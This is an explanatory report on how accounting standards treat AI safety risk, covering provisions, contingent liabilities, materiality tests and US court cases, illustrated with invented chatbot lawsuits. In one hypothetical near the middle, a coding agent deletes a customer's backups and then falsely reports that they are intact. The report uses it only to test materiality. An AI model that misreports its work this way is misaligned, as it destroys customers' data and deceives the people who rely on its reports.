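# AI Safety Risk in Financial Reporting: Materiality, Provisions and Contingent Liabilities

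## What do accounting rules require a company to say about possible losses?

The financial statements a company regularly publishes include a balance sheet of what it owns and owes, an income statement, a statement of cash flows, and notes that explain the figures. Accounting standards are the rules for preparing these statements, and some of them cover losses that may never happen, such as damages from a lawsuit the company could lose. AI developers face possible losses like this from AI safety risk, the chance that a model causes harm because it fails, someone misuses it, or it acts against its developer's intentions. A safety incident is an event in which such harm occurs or nearly occurs.

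Accountants consider whether a company has an obligation, meaning that it owes somebody something and will probably have to pay. A frightening near miss may therefore not appear in the accounts, while a routine software fault that entitles thousands of customers to refunds may wipe out much of the year's profit.

### Who reads the accounts and who writes the rules

Listed companies in most countries outside the United States use IFRS Accounting Standards, which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes. The IASB's *Disclosures about Uncertainties in the Financial Statements* (2025) identifies the "primary users" of financial statements as existing and potential investors, lenders and other creditors, who want to judge the company's future cash inflows and how well its managers have looked after its resources. Other people, such as a patient misled by a chatbot or a safety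 researcher, may find the accounts useful, but the board does not write its rules mainly for them. Harm to these outsiders enters the accounts only to the extent that it creates a cost for the company. Even then, the company reports only what is material, meaning information whose omission or misstatement could reasonably be expected to influence investors' and lenders' decisions.

The IASB and its sister board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), belong to the IFRS Foundation, a not-for-profit body. The ISSB's standards cover sustainability-related risks and apply outside the financial statements. The Foundation's *Use of IFRS Standards by jurisdiction* profiles 170 jurisdictions, including some that keep their own rules.

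The United States is the most important of them. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes its rules, US GAAP, and the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires American companies registered with it to use them. In 2007 the SEC agreed to accept IFRS accounts from foreign companies without a reconciliation to US GAAP, provided the accounts follow the standards exactly as the IASB issued them.

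### The four places where a possible loss can appear

The strongest treatment is a provision, a liability of uncertain timing or amount. Under the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37), a company records a provision when a past event has left it with a present obligation, it will probably have to pay, and it can estimate the amount reliably. Accountants call this recognition. The amount goes into the balance sheet as a liability and comes off profit in the same year, perhaps long before any cash leaves the company. (The IASB has proposed three changes to the tests for recognising and measuring provisions, which ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, still lists as proposals.)

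A contingent liability can arise in two situations. In the first, it is uncertain whether the company has an obligation, and events not fully within its control will settle the question. In the second, the company has an obligation, but payment is not probable or the amount cannot be measured reliably. In both cases, the company discloses the matter in the notes, with an estimate of the financial effect where practicable, but does not recognize the amount on the balance sheet, so reported profit is unaffected. It may omit the disclosure only if the chance of paying anything is remote. A company cannot easily avoid recognizing a loss by claiming that it cannot be measured reliably, because the IASB expects that to be true only in "extremely rare" cases.

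A note on uncertain assumptions is weaker still, and it covers only items already in the balance sheet. Under IAS 8, the IASB's standard on the basis for preparing accounts, a company must describe the assumptions about the future that carry a significant risk of a material change to a recorded asset or liability within the next financial year. The company names the item and gives its amount, and may also show how much the amount would change if the assumption did. (For accounts from before 2027, the same duty usually comes from paragraph 125 of the older IAS 1, whose terms appear in Better Regulation's *Disclosure of major sources of estimation uncertainty*.) An assumption that affects no recorded figure doesn't require this note, however worrying it is.

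The last kind of disclosure is the risk narrative, the written account of risks outside the financial statements, such as the risk factors in a prospectus. Securities law and stock exchange rules govern most of it, and the auditor's opinion covers only the financial statements and their notes. A company needs no past event, claimant or estimate to describe a danger here, so the gravest warnings appear only in this part of the document. These warnings do not reduce profit. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, including a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

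### One chatbot, from foreseen danger to expected loss

An invented case shows how one danger moves between these places. A developer that reports under IFRS, with a 31 December year-end, sells a general-purpose chatbot. During the first year, its own testers find that the chatbot sometimes tells people with heart conditions that they can stop taking prescribed medicine. As far as anyone knows, no user has followed this advice.

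If a company foresees a danger but nobody has yet been harmed, it records no provision and discloses no contingent liability, because both depend on a past event. The sale of a faulty product can be such an event if it came with a promise, such as a warranty or a contractual right to compensation. The IASB's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets Illustrative Examples* treat the sale of goods under warranty as the event that creates the obligation. Without a promise or law of that sort, test results alone do not create an obligation.

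If the company also plans to spend 5 million on retraining the model, it cannot record a provision for that money either. The closest official example is a factory whose owner must by law fit smoke filters by a certain date. Even after the deadline, the owner records no provision for the cost of the filters, because it could still avoid the expense by changing how it operates. It may, however, have to record a provision for fines if it runs the factory unlawfully after that date. Similarly, the company could avoid spending the 5 million by withdrawing the chatbot's medical answers.

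The remaining places to disclose the danger are the risk narrative and, in some circumstances, the note on assumptions. Suppose the developer bought a health-app business and carries it at 200 million, a value that holds only if regulators let the chatbot keep answering medical questions. In a similar example from the IASB, a manufacturer tests its plant for a fall in value and finds none, but must still disclose its assumptions about future climate regulation because a fairly small change in them could force a material write-down within a year. The board used climate examples because investors had complained most about climate reporting, but it noted that the principles apply equally to other uncertainties. The developer might therefore have to disclose the foreseen danger in the notes because it affects an asset's value, a year or more before the danger could appear there as a debt to an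 injured user.

**A user has been hurt.** In November of the second year, a user stops taking the medicine and ends up in hospital. There is now a safety incident and a past event, but still no claim, and the company may know only what is in its own logs.

Under IAS 37, the developer has to judge from all the available evidence whether an obligation more likely than not existed at 31 December, whether or not anyone has sued. That evidence includes the opinions of lawyers and other experts, and anything that emerges between the year-end and the day the directors approve the accounts. Even if the lawyers think the law probably makes the developer liable, the chance of actually paying could be small if the user never connects the illness with the chatbot. In that case, the developer discloses the matter in the notes as a contingent liability, or leaves it out of the accounts if the chance of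 payment is remote.

This stage is the most awkward of the four, and the IASB has struggled with it. In an earlier, unfinished attempt to rewrite IAS 37, the board drafted two examples. In one, a company had sold harmful food, and the obligation arose when legal proceedings began. In the other, a hospital had been negligent in an operation, and the obligation arose from the negligence itself. The IASB's *Revisiting lawsuits*, a staff paper on the comments, reports that many respondents thought the examples contradictory, and that some asked why, in the food example, the start of proceedings should count for more than the deaths of ten people. The question matters to AI developers because they may see harm in their own records well before any victim or lawyer does.

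US GAAP has a more specific rule for cases where a potential claimant has shown no awareness of having a claim. The company must disclose the possible claim only if it thinks that someone will probably bring it and that an unfavorable outcome is at least reasonably possible. A developer could therefore know of the hospital case and properly leave it out of its notes.

**A claim is filed.** In the third year the user sues for 20 million. The developer disputes liability, and its lawyers advise that it will probably win. The IASB gives a similar example, in which ten people die after a wedding, possibly from food that the company sold, and the company contests the case. In the first year its lawyers expect it to win, so it records no provision. It discloses a contingent liability unless the chance of paying is remote. The chatbot's developer does the same, so the claim does not affect its profit.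 Its notes describe the lawsuit and, where practicable, the likely financial effect, the uncertainties, and any prospect of recovering the money, such as from an insurer. The developer's estimate of the financial effect may be far lower than the 20 million claimed.

**The company expects to lose.** A year later, the court has admitted damaging internal test results, and the lawyers now expect the developer to lose. The developer therefore records a provision, as the company does in the wedding case. If its best estimate of the cost is 6 million, its liabilities rise by 6 million and its pre-tax profit falls by the same amount, even though it has not paid anything yet. If the case settles for 8 million the following year, only the extra 2 million reduces that year's profit.

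The IASB gives provisions that depend on ongoing litigation as an example of an estimate that rests on uncertain future events. If there is a significant risk of a material change within a year, the developer would now name the 6 million in its note on assumptions and might add that the outcome could be between 2 and 15 million. Investors would learn that the company expects to pay and how unsure it is of the amount.

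### Losses from AI that are not about safety

AI companies face many legal claims that don't involve a model causing harm, and copyright is the clearest case. In the *Bartz* class action, book authors sued Anthropic over copies of their works, and the company settled. Anthropic made a first payment of $450 million on August 19, 2026, according to a court status report cited in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The second payment is due on September 25, 2027, or 30 days after a qualifying funding event if that comes sooner. The loss came from how Anthropic had obtained books, not from a model failing, being misused or escaping its developer's control, so it falls outside AI safety risk as defined here.

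It is still useful because it shows what the accounting rules handle well. The copying had already happened, a known group of people had a legal claim, and the settlement set the amount owed. Few safety risks have all three features. The risk that a future model will help somebody attack a power grid involves no past event, no claimant and no agreed amount, though the loss could be many times larger.

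Other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus about its dispute with the US Department of War, which Nolan reports followed the company's refusal to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute is about dangerous uses of AI, but the loss investors are warned about would come from a government blacklisting and nervous customers, so the risk is political and commercial.

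### Which developers report under which rules

MiniMax, a Chinese developer of language and video models, is the clearest IFRS case because it states in its Hong Kong listing document that it prepared its accounts under IFRS Accounting Standards as issued by the IASB. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is also listed in Hong Kong, but the listing alone doesn't show which rules it follows, because the exchange accepts IFRS, Hong Kong's own closely matching standards and, from mainland companies, Chinese standards.

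The big American developers fall under US GAAP. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the form American companies use to register shares for a first public sale, shows a Delaware company applying to list on Nasdaq. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is also American, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that SpaceX's S-1 is on EDGAR, the SEC's public database. Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) reported that OpenAI submitted an S-1 confidentially in June 2026 without deciding when to list. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter by the commentator capefearadvisors, says OpenAI's audited figures for 2025 came out through the press, and puts revenue at $13.07 billion and the operating loss at $20.92 billion. Headline figures like these don't show contingent liabilities, which a company describes in the notes to its financial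 statements.

The choice of accounting rules can determine whether a company records a loss or only describes it in the notes. "Probable" means more likely than not under IFRS, but under US GAAP it means likely to occur, which accountants in practice treat as a higher threshold. Suppose MiniMax and Anthropic each faced the chatbot lawsuit, and their lawyers put the chance of losing at 60 per cent. MiniMax, reporting under IFRS, would have to record a provision. Anthropic, reporting under US GAAP, could well decide that 60 per cent is not high enough, describe the case only in its notes, and report a higher profit as a result.

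## When is a risk or an incident material?

The duties described so far, from recording a provision to writing a note on assumptions, apply only to material information. A developer facing a chatbot lawsuit therefore has to decide whether the lawsuit matters enough to investors for the rule on lawsuits to apply, as well as what that rule would require. Managers have a good deal of discretion in judging materiality, because neither the IASB nor the SEC has set an amount above which a loss is material.

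### The IFRS definition

Under IFRS, information is material if "omitting, misstating or obscuring" it "could reasonably be expected to ..." the decisions that primary users make on the basis of a company's financial reports (IAS 1, paragraph 7). IFRS 18 keeps this test when it replaces IAS 1 for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027, though companies may adopt it earlier. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS Practice Statement 2 Making Materiality Judgements* is the fullest official guide to the definition, but companies don't have to follow it.

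A company can omit a settlement, misstate it by reporting 60 million as 6 million, or obscure it by publishing it where readers will probably miss it, such as in one sentence among forty pages of general warnings about AI. One of the IFRS Foundation's examples of obscuring is including an excessive amount of immaterial information, so a developer can't protect itself by disclosing everything it can think of.

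Information "could reasonably be expected to influence" a decision even if it couldn't change that decision by itself. If an investor would still have bought the shares, but only at a lower price, the information influenced the decision. The company may assume that its readers know something about business and study the accounts carefully.

Primary users can't demand information from the company and have to rely on what it publishes. They include potential investors, so a wholly owned subsidiary can't limit its notes to what its parent wants to know. The company has to meet the needs that these users have in common. In one of the Foundation's examples, twenty investors each hold 5 per cent of a company, and one of them wants to know what it spends in a particular place because he has another business there. The company can ignore his request. It could also ignore a shareholder with a private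 interest in how often people trick its chatbot into breaking its rules, unless other investors wanted the figure too. But investors, lenders and other creditors don't all have to share a need. The company must also meet a need that only lenders have in common, such as knowing that it may breach a loan condition.

A company also cannot leave material information out of its accounts just because it has already published it elsewhere. Some AI developers write long public reports on their own incidents, but they still have to explain any incident that is material to the accounts in the accounts themselves.

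### Why size and nature both count

The practice statement suggests four steps. The company first identifies information that might be material, starting with what the standards require and adding anything else its primary users would need. It then assesses which of this information is material. Next it organizes the draft so that the important matters stand out, and finally it reviews the whole draft, in case items that seemed immaterial individually are material together. The cost of producing the information is not a reason to call it immaterial.

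A company usually assesses materiality by size first, comparing the item with revenue, profit, cash flow or another measure its investors watch. It has to include items it hasn't recorded, such as contingent liabilities. An item can be material because of its size alone, but if it is small, the company still has to consider what kind of item it is.

In one IFRS Foundation example, a company hires a firm controlled by one of its senior managers to maintain its offices. The fee is too small to be material by size alone, but investors have reason to be suspicious of such deals, so the company applies a lower threshold and discloses the contract. In another example, a company sells an old vehicle at the market price to a firm with the same sort of connection. This sale falls below even the lower threshold, so the company does not disclose it.

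The materiality threshold can fall to zero for matters that primary users scrutinize closely. Safety incidents at a leading AI developer may qualify if investors and lenders follow them closely, but heavy press coverage alone wouldn't show that they do.

### The American cases

American courts developed a similar test in shareholder lawsuits. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought 34 per cent of TSC and placed five nominees on its board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve the sale of all TSC's assets to National. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the companies had left out facts about how much control National already had over TSC.

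An appeals court had ruled that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, or would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. As under IFRS, the fact need not have changed anyone's decision. Justice Thurgood Marshall worried that under a looser test, managers afraid of liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

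Most AI safety risks concern events that may never happen. The important case on the materiality of such events is *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although its officers had been meeting a possible buyer. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued when the merger went ahead. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The US Supreme Court disagreed and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability balanced against its magnitude for the company. It endorsed an earlier opinion by Judge Henry Friendly, who had reasoned that because being bought ends a small company's existence, news of a merger can become material earlier than news of a lesser deal, even though most early talks fail.

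NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)* describes this test as probability multiplied by magnitude. The Court itself wrote only of balancing the two, and in a footnote it declined to address other kinds of speculative information, such as earnings forecasts. Applying the test to AI accidents is a natural extension, but it goes beyond what the Court decided.

The case closest to an AI safety incident is the US Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), which concerned a cold remedy. Investors alleged that Matrixx knew some users of its Zicam nasal products had lost their sense of smell. One doctor had telephoned the company about the problem in 1999, and by September 2003 another had seen ten patients with it. Matrixx nevertheless told investors that Zicam was "poised for growth". Zicam Cold Remedy brought in about 70 per cent of its sales. In November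 the company warned investors that product liability claims could seriously damage it, but did not mention that two users had already sued. When a newswire reported that the US drug regulator was looking into complaints, the shares fell about 12 per cent, from $13.55 to $11.97.

Matrixx's defense, as the National Law Review recounts it, was that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be material. The justices unanimously rejected that rule. They didn't adopt the opposite one either. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Limited adverse-event reports can be relevant to investors, says Supreme Court* (2011) quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's caution that drug companies need not disclose every report of harm. There has to be something more than the bare existence of reports, and a court looks for it in their source, content and context. (The Court ruled only that the investors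 had alleged enough to continue with their case.)

*Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, suggests that the decision may affect any company that judges its products' safety by statistics, such as a car maker. AI developers constantly judge safety this way. If credible outsiders had reported a dangerous failure in the product that earned most of a developer's revenue, the developer probably could not defend its failure to disclose the problem just by showing that it was rare in testing.

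These cases are about misleading investors. The SEC's main anti-fraud rule forbids false statements about material facts, and omissions that make other statements misleading. A company that has said nothing on a subject doesn't break this rule by withholding a material fact about it, although an accounting standard or a registration form may require it to disclose the fact.

For errors in the accounts themselves, American companies look to the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which gives the views of the agency's staff and is not a formal rule. It describes a hypothetical company whose managers and auditor leave in place errors that overstate net income by 4 per cent, because many accountants treat anything under 5 per cent as immaterial. The staff accepted the 5 per cent threshold only as a starting point. A smaller error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit,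 hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, keeps the company within its loan conditions, raises managers' bonuses or conceals an unlawful transaction. Managers should also take into account whether, from past experience, they expect the share price to jump or fall on the news.

The "could reasonably be expected to influence" test looks slightly easier to meet than the "substantial likelihood" test. But both leave so much to judgment that a developer would probably rarely get a different answer by switching tests.

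### Three cases at a developer with $10 billion of revenue

An auditor first chooses a working threshold. For a company with steady profits, this is often about 5 per cent of profit before tax. Many AI developers make losses, and for such companies auditors often use 0.5 to 1 per cent of revenue instead. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is $50 million to $100 million.

Auditors use these percentages by convention, and the choice of benchmark can matter more than the percentage. On the figures reported for OpenAI in 2025, 1 per cent of revenue is about $131 million, while 5 per cent of the operating loss is about $1.05 billion. An auditor who mechanically used the loss would tolerate errors about eight times as large as one who used revenue.

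Suppose first that the developer pays $5 million to settle a claim from a user whom its chatbot harmed. This is 0.05 per cent of revenue, a tenth of the bottom of the auditor's range, so the developer can leave it out if the claim is a one-off. It would have to reconsider if the money went to a director's relative, or if the settlement hid a breach of the law. It would also have to count similar cases together, and twelve such settlements would cost $60 million, which is within the auditor's range. If another thousand users have the same complaint, the possible cost is $5 billion. The thousand claims still to come are then the material information, and the settlement matters mainly as evidence of what each might cost.

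Now suppose that the developer faces a 2 per cent chance of losing $5 billion. The expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, is $100 million:

0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million

This is at the top of the auditor's range. But if the probability is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $50 million, and if it is 4 per cent, $200 million. For an accident of a kind that has never happened, nobody can reliably tell 1 per cent from 4, so multiplying probability by loss can't settle a close case.

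The expected loss of $100 million also leaves out the range of possible outcomes, which investors care about. The developer will lose either nothing or half a year's revenue, and a bank that has lent to a developer with $3 billion in cash would worry far more about that risk than about a certain bill for $100 million. There is a good case for calling the risk material under either set of rules, even on the lower estimate of its probability.

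Even if the risk is material, it may not appear in the accounts. The developer would not record a provision for a loss with a 2 per cent chance of occurring. If somebody has already made a claim, the developer may well regard the chance of paying as remote and omit the contingent liability note too. A loss from a future accident would still belong in the risk narrative. If something is material, a company cannot omit a disclosure that the rules already require, but it only occasionally has to make one that no specific rule requires.

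In the last case, the direct cost of the incident is small. The developer's flagship model brings in $7 billion, or 70 per cent of its revenue. While working as a coding agent for a customer, the model deletes the customer's backups and then reports that they are intact. The refund and the engineers' time cost $300,000, which is 0.003 per cent of revenue and far too small to be material by size. The engineers then find that the fault is in the model itself, and they don't know how to fix it. If customers who account for a tenth of the flagship's sales leave, the developer loses $700 million in annual revenue, seven times the top of the auditor's range.

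Matrixx was in much the same position, as its main product also earned about 70 per cent of its sales. Unlike Matrixx, however, a developer can sometimes repair its product for every customer within days. If it did so before the year-end and the customers stayed, the incident would probably be immaterial. The IFRS Foundation expects companies to repeat the materiality judgment at each reporting date for reasons like this.

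If the fault persists, investors would certainly want to know about it, but perhaps not from the accounts, which cover assets, liabilities, income and expenses but not future sales. As with the health-app business, the fault belongs in the notes only if it casts doubt on a recorded figure, and otherwise in the risk narrative. A developer that assured American investors the model was reliable while the fault persisted would take much the same risk as Matrixx did.

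### Explaining that a risk has had no effect

A company may have to tell investors that a risk has had no effect on its accounts. The IASB included an example of this in its November 2025 guidance because investors had complained that companies wrote at length about climate change in other reports but barely mentioned it in their financial statements.

A manufacturer plans to cut its emissions over ten years by buying more efficient equipment and changing some of its raw materials. It describes the plan in a report published alongside its accounts, and finds that the plan affects no figure in the accounts. It will keep its factories until the end of their useful lives and use up its existing materials before it switches. The factories can still earn back their carrying amount, and the cost and timing of cleaning up its sites stay the same. None of the specific standards requires it to tell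 investors that the plan has no effect on the accounts.

The manufacturer must still consider, under paragraph 20 of IFRS 18 (paragraph 31 of IAS 1 until IFRS 18 takes effect), whether investors could understand its position from the required disclosures alone. Someone who had read the plan might well suspect that the old equipment was losing value. The manufacturer also faces large climate risks and operates in countries whose governments have adopted climate policies. It therefore decides that the plan's lack of effect on its financial statements is itself material, and explains why there is no effect. In the board's contrasting example, a service company with low emissions and little exposure to climate risk decides that it need not make such a disclosure.

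Many commenters on the draft feared that the first scenario would produce pages of boilerplate. The board replied that a company should add such an explanation only if it is material to the accounts as a whole, and that it need not guess what individual readers want. *IASB publishes illustrative examples* (2025), a bulletin from the international accounting firm BDO, calls these explanations "negative disclosures". They are unusual in financial statements, and BDO doesn't think every company will have to make them.

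The same reasoning applies fairly well to AI safety. Suppose a developer reporting under IFRS promises in its annual report to withdraw any model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and has $2 billion of servers and development costs on its balance sheet. An investor could reasonably ask whether those assets would keep their value if the developer had to withdraw a model. The developer might answer that no current model is close to having that capability, that the servers can run other models, and that its contracts let it substitute an older model without paying refunds. This answer would be much more useful than another general warning.

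The absence of a risk can be material too. The IFRS Foundation describes a bank that holds hardly any debt from a country in financial trouble, while its competitors hold a great deal. The bank tells its investors this because it shows how well its managers have protected its money. An AI developer with no consumer chatbot might do the same if its rivals were facing lawsuits over harm to children.

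Other parts of the climate example fit AI developers less well. The manufacturer's plan appears in a financial report that accompanies the accounts, whereas AI developers make many of their safety promises in technical documents on their websites. The general duty to step back would still apply, but a developer could argue that the example doesn't cover its case. The manufacturer's plan also has a timetable, so the manufacturer can show that it will replace its factories only when they wear out. It is much harder for a developer to show that its promise won't soon leave a data center idle, because the promise depends on a future test result.

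The board adds that what is material will typically differ between the accounts and a sustainability report, because the two have different purposes. None of this guidance applies to companies that report under US GAAP.

### Is a rare catastrophe always material?

Some of the losses that AI developers warn about are so large that they seem to pass any test of materiality, however unlikely they are. Suppose that investors value a developer at $500 billion and its auditor uses a threshold of $100 million. If probability and magnitude are simply multiplied together, any event that would destroy the company passes the threshold once its chance exceeds one in 5,000:

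$100 million ÷ $500 billion = 0.0002, or 0.02 per cent

(The sum is capped at $500 billion because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, even if other people lose more.) Judge Friendly's remark about the death of a company supports the same conclusion. The Supreme Court in *Basic* also rejected the argument that uncertain news should be withheld because investors might misunderstand it, quoting another court's complaint that this "assumes that investors are nitwits". On this view, a developer should report the small chance of disaster and let investors decide how much to discount it.

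One in 5,000 is a very low bar. A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would clear it for many technology companies, and so might a severe pandemic or an earthquake at the head office. Supermarkets would have to report the risk of nuclear war. Investors would then get the avalanche of information that Justice Marshall feared. A company that reported so many remote disasters might even breach IFRS, because a long list of them can obscure material information.

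This objection shows that a huge loss is not *always* material. Friendly wrote that news of a merger can become material at an earlier stage, not that it is material from the first telephone call. In *Basic* the US Supreme Court also held that no single event or factor, short of completing the deal, need be enough to make merger talks material. A rule that magnitude alone is enough would be the kind of bright line that the Court refused to draw in *Basic* and *Matrixx*.

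But the objection doesn't apply to a developer that has evidence of its own. A supermarket adds nothing to the total mix of information by mentioning nuclear war, because everybody knows about it and it threatens every company. But if a developer's unpublished test shows that its next model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, investors can't learn of the result elsewhere, and it changes the risk for that company in particular.

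The Court suggested judging the likelihood of a merger from board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. For an AI catastrophe, the equivalents might be failed safety tests, a board's decision to delay a release, or an insurer's refusal to provide cover. A developer with evidence like this can't dismiss the risk as immaterial merely because the probability is small or hard to calculate. Without such evidence, a developer has little to report beyond a danger that investors can already learn about from public sources.

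## When must a company record a provision for harm its model has caused?

A developer that has decided an incident is material still has to work out whether the cost reduces this year's profit. It may record a provision only if it has a present obligation from a past event, payment is probable, and it can estimate the amount reliably. If any of these conditions is not met, it may not record a provision even as a precaution. The past-event condition causes AI developers the most trouble, because many months can pass between building a model and paying for the harm it does.

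### Which event creates the obligation?

The past event must leave the company with "no realistic alternative" to paying, either because the law would force it to pay or because its own conduct has given others good reason to expect that it will. Accountants call an obligation constructive if it comes only from the company's conduct.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot in March and releases it in June. In October the chatbot tells a user with a heart condition to stop taking their medicine. The user is hospitalised in November and sues the following February. The developer's financial year ends on 31 December, so it matters which of these events created the obligation.

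Training the model harms nobody outside the company and gives nobody a claim. But if the law required a license for training and the company had none, it could owe a fine for training it had already done.

Releasing a model doesn't usually create a duty to pay, unless the developer sells it with a promise such as a warranty. A harmful output can create one, but only if a contract or a law requires payment for it. For example, a clinic's contract might set a fixed sum for every wrong dosage. But someone who reads bad medical advice and ignores it generally has no claim for damages.

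For most compensation claims, the past event is the injury. The IASB's proposed changes to IAS 37, *Provisions—Targeted Improvements* (2024), support this reading by listing "causing environmental damage or other harm to another party" among the actions that can create an obligation.

Under the present standard, the February lawsuit comes too late to be the past event, but it is evidence about an obligation that may have existed since November. If the lawsuit arrives before the directors approve the accounts, and the lawyers expect to lose, the developer charges the cost to the year of the injury. The IASB's unfinished rewrite of the standard made the start of proceedings decisive in its food example, because the company must then stand ready to do whatever the court orders. A 2006 IASB staff paper on the rewrite listed the opposite point, that the start of proceedings does not obligate a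 company.

The same staff paper treated the chance that an outsider would detect a breach as irrelevant to whether a liability exists. A developer that finds the injury in its own logs therefore can't argue that it owes nothing because nobody else knows. The chance of detection affects only whether the developer will probably have to pay.

Whether the output or the injury triggers the provision matters most around the year-end. If the chatbot gives the advice on 20 December and the user falls ill on 10 January, the developer has caused no harm by 31 December. The cost belongs to the following year, unless a contract or law made the developer liable for the advice itself.

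A harm can also become an obligation long after it happens. In one of the IASB's examples, an oil company has polluted land for years in a country with no clean-up law. It records a provision once a law requiring it to clean up land already polluted is virtually certain to pass. A bill that made AI developers compensate people for past injuries would have the same effect, but one that covered only future injuries would not.

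### Costs the company could still avoid

A company records no provision for spending it can still avoid. This rule excluded the retraining and the smoke filters, and it excludes most other safety spending too. It can apply even when the law requires the spending, as in the IASB's example of an airline that must overhaul its aircraft every three years. The airline records no provision for the next overhaul because it could sell the aircraft first. A developer that must by law pay for a yearly safety audit of its model is in the same position, since it could withdraw the model before the audit is due.

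The rule is easy to apply too widely. In 2022 the IFRS Interpretations Committee, which answers questions about how to apply the standards, considered carmakers that had missed a government emissions target and had to make up the shortfall with credits, either by buying them or by earning them with cleaner cars the next year. The committee decided, in a ruling that the IASB reprints with IAS 37, that this choice affected only how the carmakers settled the obligation, which they had already created by making the cars. Likewise, a developer whose agents have damaged customers' systems can't avoid a provision just because it can choose between paying for repairs and doing them itself.

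A company records a provision only for damage already done. In an example from the IASB, an oil company has built a rig but pumped no oil. It provides for removing the rig and repairing the damage from construction, which make up 90 per cent of the eventual cost, but not for the 10 per cent that will come from extraction. Similarly, if a faulty agent has broken into 40 companies' networks by 31 December, the developer provides for those 40 but not for another 15 it expects the fault to reach in January.

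Under IAS 37, a company also cannot record a provision for future operating losses. If customers leave after an incident and the developer expects to lose money for two years, it cannot record a provision for those losses, because it does not owe the customers anything for leaving. The expected losses are a sign that its servers or acquired businesses may have fallen in value, so it has to test those assets for a write-down.

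Shutting down a dangerous product can require a provision if the closure materially changes the scope of the business. Suppose a company's board decides on 12 December to close its companion-chatbot division. If the company tells nobody affected and takes no other step before the year-end, it records nothing. If by 20 December it has agreed a detailed plan and written to customers and staff, it records a provision for direct costs such as redundancy pay and penalties for canceled contracts. It leaves out the costs of marketing, new systems, and retraining the staff who stay, because these relate to the future business. Withdrawing one model and moving its users to another would rarely be a big enough change to require a provision of this kind.

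### Does a published safety policy create an obligation?

AI developers may publish policies that promise to pause or withdraw a model if it proves too dangerous. The closest official guidance is about climate promises. In March 2024 the Interpretations Committee considered a manufacturer that publicly commits to cutting its emissions by at least 60 per cent over nine years and offsetting the rest with carbon credits. The manufacturer has published a detailed plan and taken other steps to show that it intends to keep this commitment.

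The committee decided that the manufacturer records no provision when it makes the promise, even if the promise creates a constructive obligation. As with a law, nobody owes anything under a published policy until the event it covers has happened. The manufacturer will owe carbon credits only as it emits the gases it has promised to offset. It never records a provision for cutting its emissions, because it will spend that money on equipment, energy and materials it can use to make products and sell them at a profit.

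The developer that promises to withdraw any model that fails a test for helping people make biological weapons must first consider whether the public can validly expect it to keep the promise. The IASB's *Recognition—Constructive obligations* (2025), a staff paper, mentions several factors that the committee had discussed for climate promises, including the wording of the statement, the plans behind it, the timing, and public evidence of progress. On these factors, a developer would probably have created a valid expectation if it had once withdrawn a profitable model under its policy, but probably not if it had kept the right to rewrite the policy at any time and had used that right.

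This judgment is hard to make consistently. Companies have told the IASB that they struggle to determine what other people expect and whether the expectation is valid. One accountancy body doubted that a valid expectation would be enough to stop a company from changing its policy. That worry is reasonable for any safety policy that is expensive to keep.

Even a firm promise to pause if a model failed the test wouldn't lead to a provision while every model passed. If a model failed, the developer would have to work out what it owed and to whom. A pause might cost it billions in lost sales, but lost sales aren't a payment to anyone. It would still pay its engineers and rent its data centers, but it would receive work and computing power in return. Refunds to customers would be payments, but whether it owed any would depend on its contracts and refund practice.

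A promise to repair harm can require a provision even where no court could enforce it. In an IASB example, an oil company operates where no environmental law exists, but it has published a policy of cleaning up all its pollution and has kept to it. The company records a provision whenever it pollutes. Similarly, if a developer undertook to pay for repairing every computer system that its agents damaged, and had a record of doing so, it would have to record a provision whenever they damaged one.

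The date of such a promise can determine which year the company records the cost in. For example, a model might injure people in November to whom its developer has no legal duty. If the developer publicly agrees on 20 December to pay their medical bills, it has a constructive obligation at the December year-end. If the board agrees to this privately in December and announces it in January, the developer has no such obligation at the year-end. The January announcement would create a new obligation, unlike a January court ruling, which would be evidence of a duty that already existed.

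### Will the company probably pay, and can it estimate how much?

For a group of similar obligations, the company applies the more-likely-than-not test to the group as a whole. If a developer has 5,000 warranty customers and estimates that each has a 2 per cent chance of claiming, it expects about 100 claims and has to provide for them. If it has only one such customer, it records no provision. A developer with a large customer base therefore records losses that a smaller rival facing the same risk per customer could leave out.

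AI developers might hope to avoid a provision by arguing that no court has ever put a price on this sort of harm. That will seldom work, because the IASB accepts a range of possible outcomes as enough for an estimate. Managers can draw on similar cases and on reports from independent experts. If every amount in a continuous range is equally likely, they use the midpoint. (Estimating injuries that nobody has yet reported is harder, and needs the statistical methods that insurers use.)

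The company has to take risk into account, but it can't exaggerate the amount to be safe or treat a terrible outcome as more likely than it is. It also can't set aside money in a good year as a general reserve against AI accidents, because it may use a provision only for the expense the provision was created to cover. It reviews each provision at every reporting date and reverses it if payment is no longer probable.

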